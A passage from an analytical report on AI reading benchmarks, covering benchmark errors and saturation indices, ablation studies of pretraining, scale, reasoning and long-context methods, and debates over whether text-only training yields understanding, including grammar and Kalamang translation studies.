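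Faulty questions can also make models look worse than they are. In virology, ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all the questions, but between 86% and 93% on the sound ones alone. The paper also highlights a change in the models' ranking, with one version of Llama 3.1 rising from 16th to first. That overstates the change, because the earlier rank came from a longer list of models, and Llama had been eighth among these ten. With only 43 sound questions, the gap between the best and worst models was three answers, and Llama shared first place with three others.

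For a test without such a review, a forecaster can ask experts to check a random sample. If the true error rate is 6.5%, a sample of 100 items will typically give an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points of it, which is good enough for a rough ceiling. A quicker way to find individual faults is to check the items on which better systems tend to do worse. Rodriguez and colleagues found far more annotation errors among such items in SQuAD, according to Tedeschi and colleagues. But these items can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because they are chosen for being likely to contain errors.

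### An index of saturation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a test saturated if it no longer separates the best models and their scores are near the ceiling. It calls a test stagnated if those scores are too close together but not near the ceiling. The paper measures saturation with an index from 0 to 1.

The calculation starts with the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, both as fractions. The next step is to estimate how far the gap between them could vary by chance. The usual formula divides by the number of test items, $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by an "effective" number, the square root of $n$:

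$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

The gap divided by this standard error gives a ratio, $R$, and the index follows from it:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE} \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

If the five models have the same score, $R$ is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to the chance variation. A value of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation, and 0.9 or more as very high.

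Suppose the best model scores 0.90 and the fifth 0.87 on a test with 10,000 items. The effective number of items is 100, so

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.87 \times 0.13}{100}} \approx 0.045 \qquad R = \frac{0.03}{0.045} \approx 0.67 \qquad \text{index} \approx 0.64$$

The index of 0.64 is near the top of the moderate range, but it comes from treating a test of 10,000 items as if it had 100. With all 10,000 items in the formula, the standard error shrinks to 0.0045, $R$ rises to 6.7 and the index is practically 0. By ordinary statistics, a gap of three points on 10,000 items is far too large to be chance, so the test separates these two models very well.

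Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their tests range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost always look unsaturated. When they used the full number of items instead, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them remained in the same category. The index is therefore useful for comparing tests, but a label such as "high saturation" means much less, because it depends heavily on a choice that the data don't determine.

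Small tests are less affected. On Artificial Analysis' 100-question test of long documents, the best model scores 88.7% and the third-best 86.3%. When the third-best score is used in place of the fifth-best, the index is 0.97 with the effective number of items and 0.77 with all 100 items, both of which count as high.

The index has no separate term for the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, so the top model is at the ceiling by definition. If the best model scored 31% and the fifth 30% on a very hard test with 10,000 items, the index would be 0.98, even though more than two-thirds of the items remained unsolved. By the paper's definition, this test may only have stagnated, and a new kind of model could start the scores rising again. To tell stagnation from a real ceiling, a forecaster needs an independent estimate of the ceiling, such as one based on a count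 of faulty items.

### Which tests saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text-only benchmarks, which included tests of language, coding and mathematics. Most came from large developers' model reports or from widely cited papers. Twenty-nine had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. If the formula had used the full number of items, every index would have been lower or the same, so the count could not have been higher than 29.

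Older tests were somewhat more saturated. Of those more than five years old, 54.5% had a high index, compared with 42.9% of those less than two years old. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age and size had the two most consistent effects in a model that considered many properties at once. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because a larger $n$ lowers the index even if the scores are identical. The effect of age is therefore more informative, but it comes from a single snapshot of 60 tests, which can't show how fast any one of them saturated.

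Hiding the test items made no clear difference to saturation. The paper therefore rejects the idea that public tests saturate faster, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to support that conclusion. If two of those four were saturated, the true rate among private tests could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Hidden items still help against contamination, which is a separate problem.

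Other expected differences were hard to separate from the age of the benchmarks. Multilingual tests were less saturated than English ones, but also 16 months younger on average. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented quality problems, such as contamination or wrong answers, and these were more saturated but also about 20 months older. Tests with free-form answers saturated about as much as multiple-choice ones. Tests written by experts held up better than others of similar age, which gives some support for paying experts to write questions. All these comparisons rely on public leaderboards, many of which are out of date or leave out recent models.

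### A saturated test and a mastered task

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation can be good news, because if the best models score near the ceiling on a test that fairly samples a task, they may have learned to do the task. But a test that is too small or too narrow to reveal the remaining differences and weaknesses can produce the same index.

On the long-document test, the best model missed about 11 of the 100 questions. If most of those questions have faulty reference answers, the model is close to the highest score possible. If the reference answers are sound, the model still misreads about one file in ten, and a larger or harder test would show which models make the fewest such mistakes. The top scores are the same in both cases, so someone would have to check the missed questions to find out which is true.

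Even a score at the ceiling covers only the kind of text in the test, as XLNet's lower scores on Amazon reviews showed.

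## What produced the gains

Pretraining and larger models produced most of the gains on short passages, judging by experiments that developers published between 2018 and 2020. Later methods, such as training models to write out their reasoning, have helped more with mathematics than with ordinary reading. To find the cause of a gain, researchers change only one part of a system and compare the scores. If they remove a part, they call the experiment an ablation. Few of these comparisons fully isolate the cause, because changing the design or the data often changes the amount of computing too.

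### Attention

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update the lists layer by layer. The updates rely on attention. For each token, the model takes a weighted average of the lists for the tokens in the text:

$$y_i = \sum_j w_{ij} x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the list for token $j$ before the update, $y_i$ is the list for token $i$ after it, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ in the update of token $i$. The model calculates the weights from the tokens.

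In the sentence "Ana lent Ruth an umbrella because she had left hers at home", a model updating "she" might give "Ruth" a weight of 0.6, "Ana" 0.1 and all the other words together 0.3. The new list for "she" then carries mostly information about Ruth. The words that show "she" is Ruth, "had left hers at home", come after "she". BERT can use them because each of its tokens can draw on the whole text. GPT models set the weights of all later tokens to zero, since they have to predict the next token without seeing it.

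Many earlier systems used recurrent networks such as the LSTM, which process one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A detail from 200 tokens back has to survive 200 updates, whereas a transformer can reach it in one step through attention. *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on OpenAI's first GPT model, compared the two designs. With the same training procedure, the transformer averaged 74.7 on eight GLUE tasks and the LSTM averaged 69.1. The transformer had twelve layers and the LSTM only one, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

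Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because the model compares every token with every other. A text of 1,000 tokens has about a million such pairs, and a text of 100,000 tokens has about ten billion.

### Pretraining

Radford and colleagues also trained the same transformer directly on each task, without pretraining, and its average score fell from 74.7 to 59.9. The drop varied widely between tasks. On a task that asks how similar two sentences are, with about 5,700 training examples, the score fell from 82.0 to 30.9. That accounts for more than two-fifths of the fall in the average. On MNLI, an entailment task with 392,000 examples, the score fell only from 81.8 to 75.7.

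Google ran the same comparison for T5, a transformer that handles every task by turning one text into another. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) reports that a pretrained model scored 80.9% exact match on SQuAD, while the same model without pretraining scored 50.3%. On SuperGLUE the scores were 71.4 and 53.0. Pretraining made almost no difference to translation from English to French, for which Google had very many examples. In these experiments, therefore, pretraining mainly made up for a shortage of labelled examples.

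#### BERT's hidden words

Next-word prediction fails as a training task if every token can draw on the whole text, because the model could look up the word it has to predict. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) avoided this by picking 15% of the tokens at random, hiding most of them behind a blank marker, and training the model to predict the original tokens from the rest of the text. The marker never appears in real tasks, so they replaced 10% of the chosen tokens with random words instead and left another 10% unchanged. They also trained the model to judge whether one passage had followed another in the original document.

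The table shows the results of changing these training tasks while keeping the text and the model size (110 million parameters) the same. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing.

| Training of BERT | SQuAD (F1) | MNLI (%) | MRPC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden words and consecutive passages | 88.5 | 84.4 | 86.7 |
| Hidden words only | 87.9 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
| Next word, left to right | 77.8 | 82.1 | 77.5 |
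| Next word, with a two-way LSTM added for fine-tuning | 84.9 | 82.1 | 75.7 |

Processing text from left to right lowered the score by about ten points on SQuAD, where the model must mark the start of the answer before processing the words that follow. The added LSTM passed information in both directions during fine-tuning and recovered seven of those points. Much of BERT's advantage on SQuAD therefore came from using context on both sides, and less from the hidden-word task itself.

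The T5 experiments support this. Google compared two models that had the same size and used the same amount of compute, both trained to fill gaps in a text. One could use only earlier tokens and scored 61.1% exact match on SQuAD. The other could use the whole passage in both directions and scored 78.9%. Replacing the gap-filling task with next-word prediction lowered the second model's score by only 2.1 points.

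These models were small by current standards. GPT-3 and most of its successors process text from left to right, so larger size and more training can evidently make up for much of the disadvantage.

### More training, more text and larger models

In July 2019, Facebook researchers trained new models with BERT's design, using better settings and training for much longer. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) added the changes one after another. The table gives the results for the larger version of BERT. The number of training sequences is the number of updates multiplied by the number of sequences in each update.

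| Model | Pretraining text | Training sequences (billions) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 13 GB | 0.26 | 81.8 | 86.6 |
| RoBERTa, similar text | 16 GB | 0.8 | 87.3 | 89.0 |
| with more text | 160 GB | 0.8 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| trained three times as long | 160 GB | 2.5 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| trained five times as long | 160 GB | 4.1 | 89.4 | 90.2 |

The biggest gain, 5.5 points on SQuAD 2.0, came in the first step. Liu and colleagues present this step as evidence that their settings were better, because the training text was about the same. But the model also went through three times as many sequences. When they tested most of the new settings on the smaller BERT without increasing the number of sequences, its score rose 2.8 points, from 76.3 to 79.1. If the settings helped the larger model about as much, the longer training accounts for roughly half of the 5.5 points.

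RoBERTa also dropped BERT's task of predicting whether two passages were consecutive, and its scores held steady or rose slightly. But scores fell without the task in the ablation by Devlin and colleagues. Liu and colleagues suggest that Devlin's team may have removed the task but kept feeding the model pairs of segments, which would have suited the remaining task poorly. Changing only one part of a system can give misleading results if the other parts suited the old version.

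RoBERTa scored 11.2 points higher than BERT on RACE, the Chinese school exams. In the nine months between the two papers, other teams had published models with new training tasks and attributed their gains to those tasks. RoBERTa kept BERT's hidden-word task and still matched or beat these models, so at least some of the gains came from more text and longer training.

#### The effect of size

Google trained T5 in five sizes, each on about a trillion tokens. The last column shows MultiRC's strict score, which gives no credit for partly correct answers.

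| Parameters | SuperGLUE | SQuAD (exact match, %) | MultiRC (strict, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | 79.1 | 26.3 |
| 220 million | 76.2 | 85.4 | 43.1 |
| 770 million | 82.3 | 86.7 | 50.7 |
| 3 billion | 86.4 | 88.5 | 58.3 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 | 91.3 | 63.3 |

Each model in the table is about three and a half to four times the size of the one before. The gains on SuperGLUE shrank from 12.9 points at the first step to 2.5 at the last, as scores approached the human baseline of 89.8. A larger model needs more computation per token, so the table shows the combined effect of size and training compute.

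Google ran another experiment to separate the effect of more text from the effects of its other improvements. A model about the size of the second one in the table scored 71.4 on SuperGLUE's validation items after pretraining on 34 billion tokens. With a trillion tokens, nearly 30 times as many, it scored 73.9. Changes to the training method, including some practice on labelled tasks during pretraining, raised the score to 75.6. Going from 220 million to 11 billion parameters then added 12.7 points on the test items, about three times the combined gain from the extra text and the better method.

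#### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, made it possible to skip fine-tuning. It averaged 71.8 on SuperGLUE with 32 solved examples of each task in its prompt, while BERT averaged 69.0 after fine-tuning on about 125,000 examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that GPT-3's average rose steadily with model size and the number of examples in the prompt. Going from one example to eight improved GPT-3's score about as much as fine-tuning on another 505,000 examples from related tasks improved BERT's.

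Models trained to predict hidden words can also learn from examples in a prompt, so this ability is not specific to next-word prediction. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) tested DeBERTa on SuperGLUE in the same way and found a trend very similar to GPT-3's, with the steepest gain between no examples and four. DeBERTa's scores fell with eight or more examples in the prompt, probably because the model handles texts longer than 512 tokens poorly. Learning from examples therefore also depends on a model being able to use a long prompt.

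### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning fine-tunes a model on many different tasks, each worded as a request. An entailment item, for example, might become "Does the first sentence show that most of the councillors missed the vote?" The aim is for the model to follow requests for tasks it was not trained on.

*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes FLAN, which Google made by tuning an existing model, LaMDA-PT, on more than 60 datasets. To test FLAN on one type of task, Google left that type out of the tuning. Without any examples in the prompt, FLAN generally outscored the untuned model, and it matched or beat the untuned model even when that model was given a few examples. On MultiRC, it also beat the other models in the comparison, including GPT-3. Tuning helped most with tasks that people naturally word as instructions, such as entailment and question answering.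 It helped less with unfinished sentences, which a language model completes anyway.

A few examples in the prompt could often help the untuned model about as much as instruction tuning did, so that model must already have had much of the ability. Tuning seems to have worked largely by showing the model what kind of answer to give. A forecaster who compares an untuned model with a tuned successor may mistake this effect for an improvement in reading.

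### Writing out the reasoning

Developers commonly train a reasoning model by having it write several solutions to a problem. A program checks the final answers, and the developers adjust the model so that the steps behind correct answers become more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Before reasoning models existed, users got some of the benefit by asking an ordinary model to think step by step.

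*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) examined how much that request helps. It collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers in which a model answered the same items with and without written steps. The steps raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on tasks with symbols and algorithms, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without.

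They then tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Having the models write out their steps made little or no difference on WinoGrande's pronoun puzzles or on the tests they classed as reading comprehension. That class is loose, because two of its three tests consist of school science questions without passages. MuSiQue, where the answer requires combining several facts, is a better test of reading, and writing out steps brought no overall gain there either. On MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from items where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

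Sprague and colleagues also separated planning a solution from carrying it out, and found that the steps helped mostly with carrying it out, such as doing the sums once the model had set up the equation. This suggests that reading should benefit when it involves counting or following changes, and their symbolic tasks did include some that require tracking objects.

The evidence on newer models is less direct, but mostly fits this pattern. Writing out the steps let Claude Sonnet 5.5 follow a thousand room swaps, although more reasoning barely helped the GPT-6 models on StateBench's lists. In the tests with irrelevant text, reasoning was better at preventing GPT-5.4's calculation errors than at preventing its misreadings. Alibaba reported in 2025 that its Qwen3 models did slightly worse with written reasoning than without it on RULER, which mostly tests finding facts in long texts.

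Reasoning may help more on harder questions about long documents. In the first results on LongBench v2, o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, scored 7.6 points higher than the best model that answered directly. But these were different models, so reasoning may not have caused the whole difference. A cleaner test would run one current model on the same documents with reasoning switched on and off, and report separate scores for finding facts, combining them and tracking changes.

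### Longer context windows

A weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms, so attention alone can't distinguish "man bit dog" from "dog bit man". Developers therefore give the model information about each token's position. BERT learned a separate list of numbers for each of the first 512 positions and has none for later ones. Many later models calculate this information with a formula that works for any position, but they still do badly at positions far beyond those used in training.

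One remedy is to scale down the position numbers. If a model trained on texts of 8,000 tokens has to read one of 32,000, its developers can divide every position number by four, so that token 20,000 gets position 5,000. *Periscope* (Eltahir, Obayd and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods of this kind have lengthened windows by large factors with little or no further training. These methods don't reduce the computation that attention requires.

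Training text also matters. Radford and colleagues chose a collection of books for its long continuous passages, and noted that a collection of similar size had its sentences shuffled, which destroys any connection between distant parts. Liu and colleagues measured a related effect by training one version of BERT on pairs of longer segments and another on pairs of single sentences, with about the same number of tokens per update. The single-sentence version scored 2.5 points lower on SQuAD 2.0 and 1.2 points lower on RACE. Both versions worked with at most 512 tokens, so this is only indirect evidence about training for book-length texts.

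Some forms of attention need less computation. Sparse attention compares each token with only a selection of the others. Other designs, such as the Gated DeltaNet models that learned to follow swaps in StateBench, keep a running summary of fixed size. This summary can't hold every detail of a long text, and models that rely on it alone are poor at copying and looking things up. Developers therefore usually keep some layers with full attention, and the memory for those layers still grows with every token.

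Eltahir and colleagues tested how a longer context window affects accuracy when the model stays the same. They gave Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, as much of each LongBench v2 text as would fit. It scored 36.4% with a window of 32,000 tokens, 41.9% with 131,000, 41.6% with 262,000 and 39.2% with a million. The researchers conclude that the longest window lowered accuracy even on texts that already fit in a shorter one. But on the 180 shortest texts, the model answered only about two fewer questions correctly with the longest window than with the 131,000-token one, a difference that could easily be chance.

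The larger Qwen3.5-27B gained more, apparently because a stronger model can make better use of a long context window. Doubling its window from 131,000 to 262,000 tokens raised its overall score from 53.5% to 55.9% and its score on the 108 longest texts from 50.0% to 57.4%.

### Choosing passages instead of reading everything at once

A system can also search a long text for the relevant passages and give the model only those. The usual method picks the passages closest in meaning to the question, so it misses relevant passages that don't resemble the question. Eltahir and colleagues' system, Periscope, instead uses the language model itself to locate the evidence, without extra training.

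Suppose a text has 16 chunks, arranged in four rows of four. The model answers the question once for each row and once for each column. A row is a continuous stretch, such as chunks 5 to 8, and a column is a sample from the whole text, such as chunks 3, 7, 11 and 15. Each time, the model can also reply that the chunks contain no evidence. The score of an answer is

$$\text{score} = \log p(\text{answer}) - \log p(\text{no evidence})$$

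where $p$ is the probability that the model gives each reply. Every chunk belongs to one row and one column. The system adds their scores for each answer and assigns the chunk the highest total. If one option scores well in both the second row and the third column, chunk 7 probably holds the evidence for it. The system then joins the four best chunks in their original order, and the model reads them and answers.

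A 162,000-token text splits into 324 chunks of 500 tokens, arranged in 18 rows of 18. The model reads 36 selections of 9,000 tokens and then a final 9,000.

On LongBench v2, Qwen3.5-4B with Periscope scored 41.9% using an average of about 9,000 selected tokens, the same as with its best window. The choice of chunks mattered. Given the same number of chunks, the model scored 35.8% with those most similar to the question, 33.0% with random ones and 31.2% with the first ones. Qwen3.5-27B scored 52.7% with Periscope and 55.9% with its best window.

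The method did better on the questions about whole novels in another benchmark, InfiniteBench. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 82.1% with selected chunks and 77.3% with a window of 262,000 tokens, a difference of about 11 questions out of 229.

With Periscope, the 27-billion-parameter model needed 3.1 gigabytes of memory to store the text it was processing, compared with 17.2 for its best window. But the method reads every chunk twice before the final reading, and on LongBench v2 it took about three to four times as much computation as the best window. It also requires a fixed list of answers, and its final reading does worse than the full window on questions that combine several documents. The method would be little help with claims that depend on the whole text.

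Still, the result shows that a score on long documents can depend on both the model and the software around it. On XL-DocBench, too, GPT-5.4 did better with search software than when it received the extracted text directly.

### Better algorithms or more compute?

Some researchers have tried to divide overall progress between better algorithms and more compute. They usually measure an algorithmic improvement by how much it reduces the compute needed to reach the same result, so a method that needs a third of the operations counts as a threefold gain. They fit a curve to the results of many models and attribute to algorithms whatever improvement the growth in compute does not explain.

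The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Ho and colleagues, who analysed hundreds of language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) summarizes their result as a gain of more than 10,000-fold from algorithms over ten years, while training compute itself grew about 10 million-fold. That is about 2.5 times a year from algorithms and 5 times a year from compute. Because the two gains multiply, their shares have to be worked out from powers of ten:

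$$\frac{4}{4+7} \approx 36\% \text{ from algorithms} \qquad \frac{7}{4+7} \approx 64\% \text{ from compute}$$

The share of the gains that came from algorithms is known only roughly. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Over ten years, halving every 14 months gives a gain of about 380-fold, while halving every 5 months gives about 17 million-fold. Assuming the same growth in compute, the share from algorithms could be about 27% to 51%.

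The 2025 paper also questions the method. Its researchers removed important innovations from small models one at a time, and these explained less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. They could account for most of the rest, bringing the total to 6,930-fold, only by assuming that some innovations save more compute in larger models. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributed the most. That total is also uncertain, because it relies on extrapolating from small experiments to far larger models.

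If better algorithms save proportionally more compute in larger models, no single split of the gains between algorithms and compute is correct. For example, a new design might be worth 3 times as much compute in a small model and 100 times as much in a model trained with 10,000 times the compute. Starting from the small model, the design alone would multiply effective compute by 3, and the extra compute alone would multiply it by 10,000. Together they would multiply it by a million, about 33 times the product of the separate gains. That extra factor of 33 can't be credited to either change alone because it requires both.

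*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also rejects the usual method for this reason. In an extreme case it considers, better algorithms bring no further gain until developers have enough compute to use them. If compute growth slowed in that case, a forecaster who treats algorithms and compute as independent would expect too much from new ideas.

These estimates all cover pretraining but not instruction tuning, reasoning training or passage selection. A given reduction in compute also does not correspond to a fixed gain in points on a reading test.

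### What remains unknown about current models

Nityasya, Wibowo and colleagues (2023) criticized pretraining research for mixing up possible causes of improvement and lacking proper ablations. The problem is worse for the leading models of 2026, because their developers do not publish experiments like those for BERT and T5.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored more than four times as high as its Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the hardest version of MRCR. Longer training texts, a change to attention, a larger model or reinforcement learning on similar tasks could each have contributed, but the scores alone can't show how much. They also can't show why Claude Opus 5.5 handles irrelevant pages in VELD-QA so much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Outsiders can run a finished model with and without search software, or at different reasoning settings, but only its developers could retrain it without the new data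 or with the old design.

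## Whether training on text can produce understanding

Training on more text produced much of the progress on reading tests, but some linguists argue that this method has a limit that no amount of text can overcome. Bender and Koller (2020) set out the best-known version of this argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). If that limit affects test scores, a forecaster should expect the scores to level off below human scores.

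### The argument from form and meaning

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or the sounds of speech. Meaning links a form to something outside language. When somebody says "Open the window!", that something is the speaker's wish to have a real window opened, which Bender and Koller call a communicative intent. They write meaning as a set of pairs:

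$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ the set of intents that people can use them to convey. To understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. The argument then has three premises:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and things outside language.
2. A language model learns by predicting text, so its training data contain expressions but no intents.
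3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to work out which intents belong to them.

If all three are true, a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, however much text it gets.

The third premise needs the most support, and Bender and Koller defend it with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

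Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends the sort of praise B used to send. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks, and she asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus can't help, because it would have to connect the words with real sticks and bears.

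Bender and Koller put A's last question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which generated the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot would give A sensible advice, so the thought experiment is a poor guide to which questions a model will get wrong. The sensible advice does not refute the argument, though, because a model could draw on the web's many texts about bears and improvised weapons without connecting the words to anything.

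In a second example, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub without seeing any program's inputs or outputs, and then has to work out what a new program will do. Bender and Koller consider this impossible because the training data do not show what running a program does. They also point to studies of children, who learn language by interacting with people and attending to the same things as them. Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German from it. These studies are evidence of how children learn, but they can't rule out that a very different learner with far more text could manage without interaction or shared attention.

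### Where the replies have force

Critics of the third premise reply that much of a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words. A reader can learn from texts that coconuts grow on palms, are hard, contain liquid and can be thrown, and each of these facts limits what "coconut" could refer to. Bender and Koller accept that text shows which words are similar in meaning, but they regard this as a weak reflection of actual meaning.

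An experiment with the board game Othello suggests that text can contain more than that. Researchers trained a small transformer to predict legal moves from written lists of moves. It never saw a board, but the researchers found a representation of the board inside it. When they altered this representation, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The lists evidently contained enough information for the model to reconstruct the board. Othello is a favourable case, though, because the moves determine the position completely, while no description of a coconut is complete. The model also could not have recognised a real Othello board.

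Bender and Koller answer that more text would not help the octopus, because people always have new things to talk about and it would have to memorize infinitely many exchanges. This assumes that a system trained on text can only memorize. If it can learn general rules, as the Othello model did, it can handle some exchanges it has never seen.

The second premise no longer describes the leading models. Developers also train them on images, on people's ratings of their replies and on problems with checkable answers. Bender and Koller exempt systems that get such additional information. They also exempt systems fine-tuned on reading tests, because the labels show how one text relates to another. They concede that a suitably designed system could learn part of what programs mean from Java code on GitHub, because that code includes tests that pair inputs with outputs. At most, their conclusion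 applies to pretraining on text alone.

The main problem for a forecaster is that the argument does not specify a test that a model must fail. Bender and Koller expect a text-only system to fail any "sufficiently sensitive test", but they also accept that a system might score highly by memorizing if the test does not require a perfect score. They recommended SuperGLUE and DROP as steps towards better tests. Six months after their paper appeared, systems had scored above the human baseline on SuperGLUE. Even those scores do not count against the argument, because developers had fine-tuned the systems on labelled examples.

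### Grammar judgements and simple questions

Other researchers have looked for the limit in experiments. Vittoria Dentella and two colleagues (2023) asked three language models whether sentences were grammatical, and reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a tendency to say yes. *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (Dentella, Günther and colleagues, 2023) gives ten further examples of difficult or odd sentences, of which ChatGPT-3.5 judged only one correctly. It correctly rejected "The key to the drawers are on the table", but it accepted "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to work out what it compares. Another example, "The doctor the nurse the clinic had hired met Jack", lacks a verb, which people often miss as well. Dentella and colleagues argue that people can find such errors if they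 think again.

Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy objected to this way of questioning models. Saying whether a sentence is grammatical requires knowledge about language as well as the ability to use it, and a model may have the ability without the knowledge. They recommended measuring the probabilities that a model assigns to sentences. A tester can count a model as correct if it assigns a higher probability to "The key to the drawers is on the table" than to the same sentence with "are". Hu and other colleagues later concluded that language models match human judgments on important grammatical constructions.

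Results from newer models support the view that the form of the question matters. *M-GATE* (2026) tests grammar judgements in several languages with yes-or-no questions, scored by a correlation that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored −0.16, slightly worse than guessing, and its score rose with more reasoning. In all 27 comparisons, reasoning improved translation, which requires conveying the meaning of sentences, but it made Grok 4.20 and two Mistral models worse at judging grammar.

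To avoid the objection, Dentella and colleagues also asked simple questions about content. One text reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. They put 40 such questions to seven models between December 2023 and February 2024. Each model got every question three times with no length limit and three times with a request for a one-word answer. As a group, the models did no better than guessing. GPT-4 scored highest at 83%, Llama 2 and Falcon got 66%, and Google's Bard scored below chance.

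The 400 people who answered the same questions did much better. According to the study's statistical model, a typical person would get a typical question right about 96% of the time. Dentella and colleagues also compare GPT-4 with the 51 people who made no mistakes, but any language model that made a single error would do worse than this group, so the comparison is not very informative.

The correct answer to half of the questions is "no", and some of these answers depend on an unstated assumption. For example, one question is whether Molly was kissed, given the text "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly". The text does not rule this out, but most people would answer "no" because they assume that the text mentions everything relevant. The unstated assumption can't explain all the errors, because models also failed questions that the text clearly answers. Gemini said it could not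 tell whether Franck was read to, although the text said that John had read to him.

Dentella and colleagues conclude that models lack a mechanism for combining grammar and meaning. But all seven models they tested learned mainly by predicting text, and their scores ranged from below chance to 83%. If that kind of training has a fixed limit, we cannot locate it from these results. The study did not test later models, so its scores describe only older ones. Current models' perfect answers on the South Korean exam make it unlikely that they would do as badly on the study's questions, although the exam's questions were different.

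### Learning Kalamang from a book

The Kalamang language has almost no presence on the web. In the test Machine Translation from One Book, models translate between Kalamang and English using a grammar book. According to *Cartridges* (2025), they also get a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. The usual score is chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference translation.

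*Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the early results for translation into Kalamang. The first systems scored 45.8, and a human linguist with the same materials scored 57.0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the whole book, scored 59.1. The result suggested that a model could learn a language by reading its grammar.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) tested which part of the book helped the model translate. They gave the example sentences and the explanations separately to Gemini 1.5 Flash. The table shows scores on chrF++, a version of the measure that also takes word order into account.

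| Material in the prompt | Thousands of tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list only | 9.0 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples only | 18.3 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word analysis | 22.7 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 99.6 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

When translating into Kalamang, the model scored only 0.7 points higher with the whole book than with the analysed examples. When translating into English, it scored 0.3 points lower with the whole book than with the plain examples. It did worse with only the explanations than with a plain word list. Scores closely followed the share of the test's words that appeared in the prompt. Aycock and colleagues conclude that the model learned from the examples and made no effective use of the explanations. They also criticize the original test for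 having only 50 short, easy sentences in each direction, and point out that the linguist could learn from the test sentences while taking the test.

GPT-4.1, released in 2025, showed the same pattern. Shaw and colleagues report a chrF of 17.4 without materials, 56.7 with translated sentences, and 58.2 with the grammar as well. The 1.5-point gain from adding the grammar is smaller than the chance variation in either score.

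People may not get much more out of a grammar than models do. Shaw and colleagues had a linguist who did not know Kanuri, a West African language, translate 102 sentences into it with a grammar and a dictionary. The linguist scored 19.3, while GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 with the dictionary and the grammar's example sentences, and 17.7 when it got the full grammar. The linguist's result suggests that descriptive grammars are poor material for learning to translate, so a model's failure to benefit from one is weak evidence of a defect specific to models.

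Newer experiments have used smaller models. Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, gave Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models a dictionary and the grammar rules relevant to each sentence in Xibe and Chintang, two languages of Asia. When the prompt also included a step-by-step analysis of the sentence's structure, based on linguists' annotations, most models' scores rose, by up to 11.9 chrF points. Models trained on such analyses learned the format but often got the content wrong. The models could apply grammar to a sentence that had already been analysed, but could not reliably analyse it themselves.

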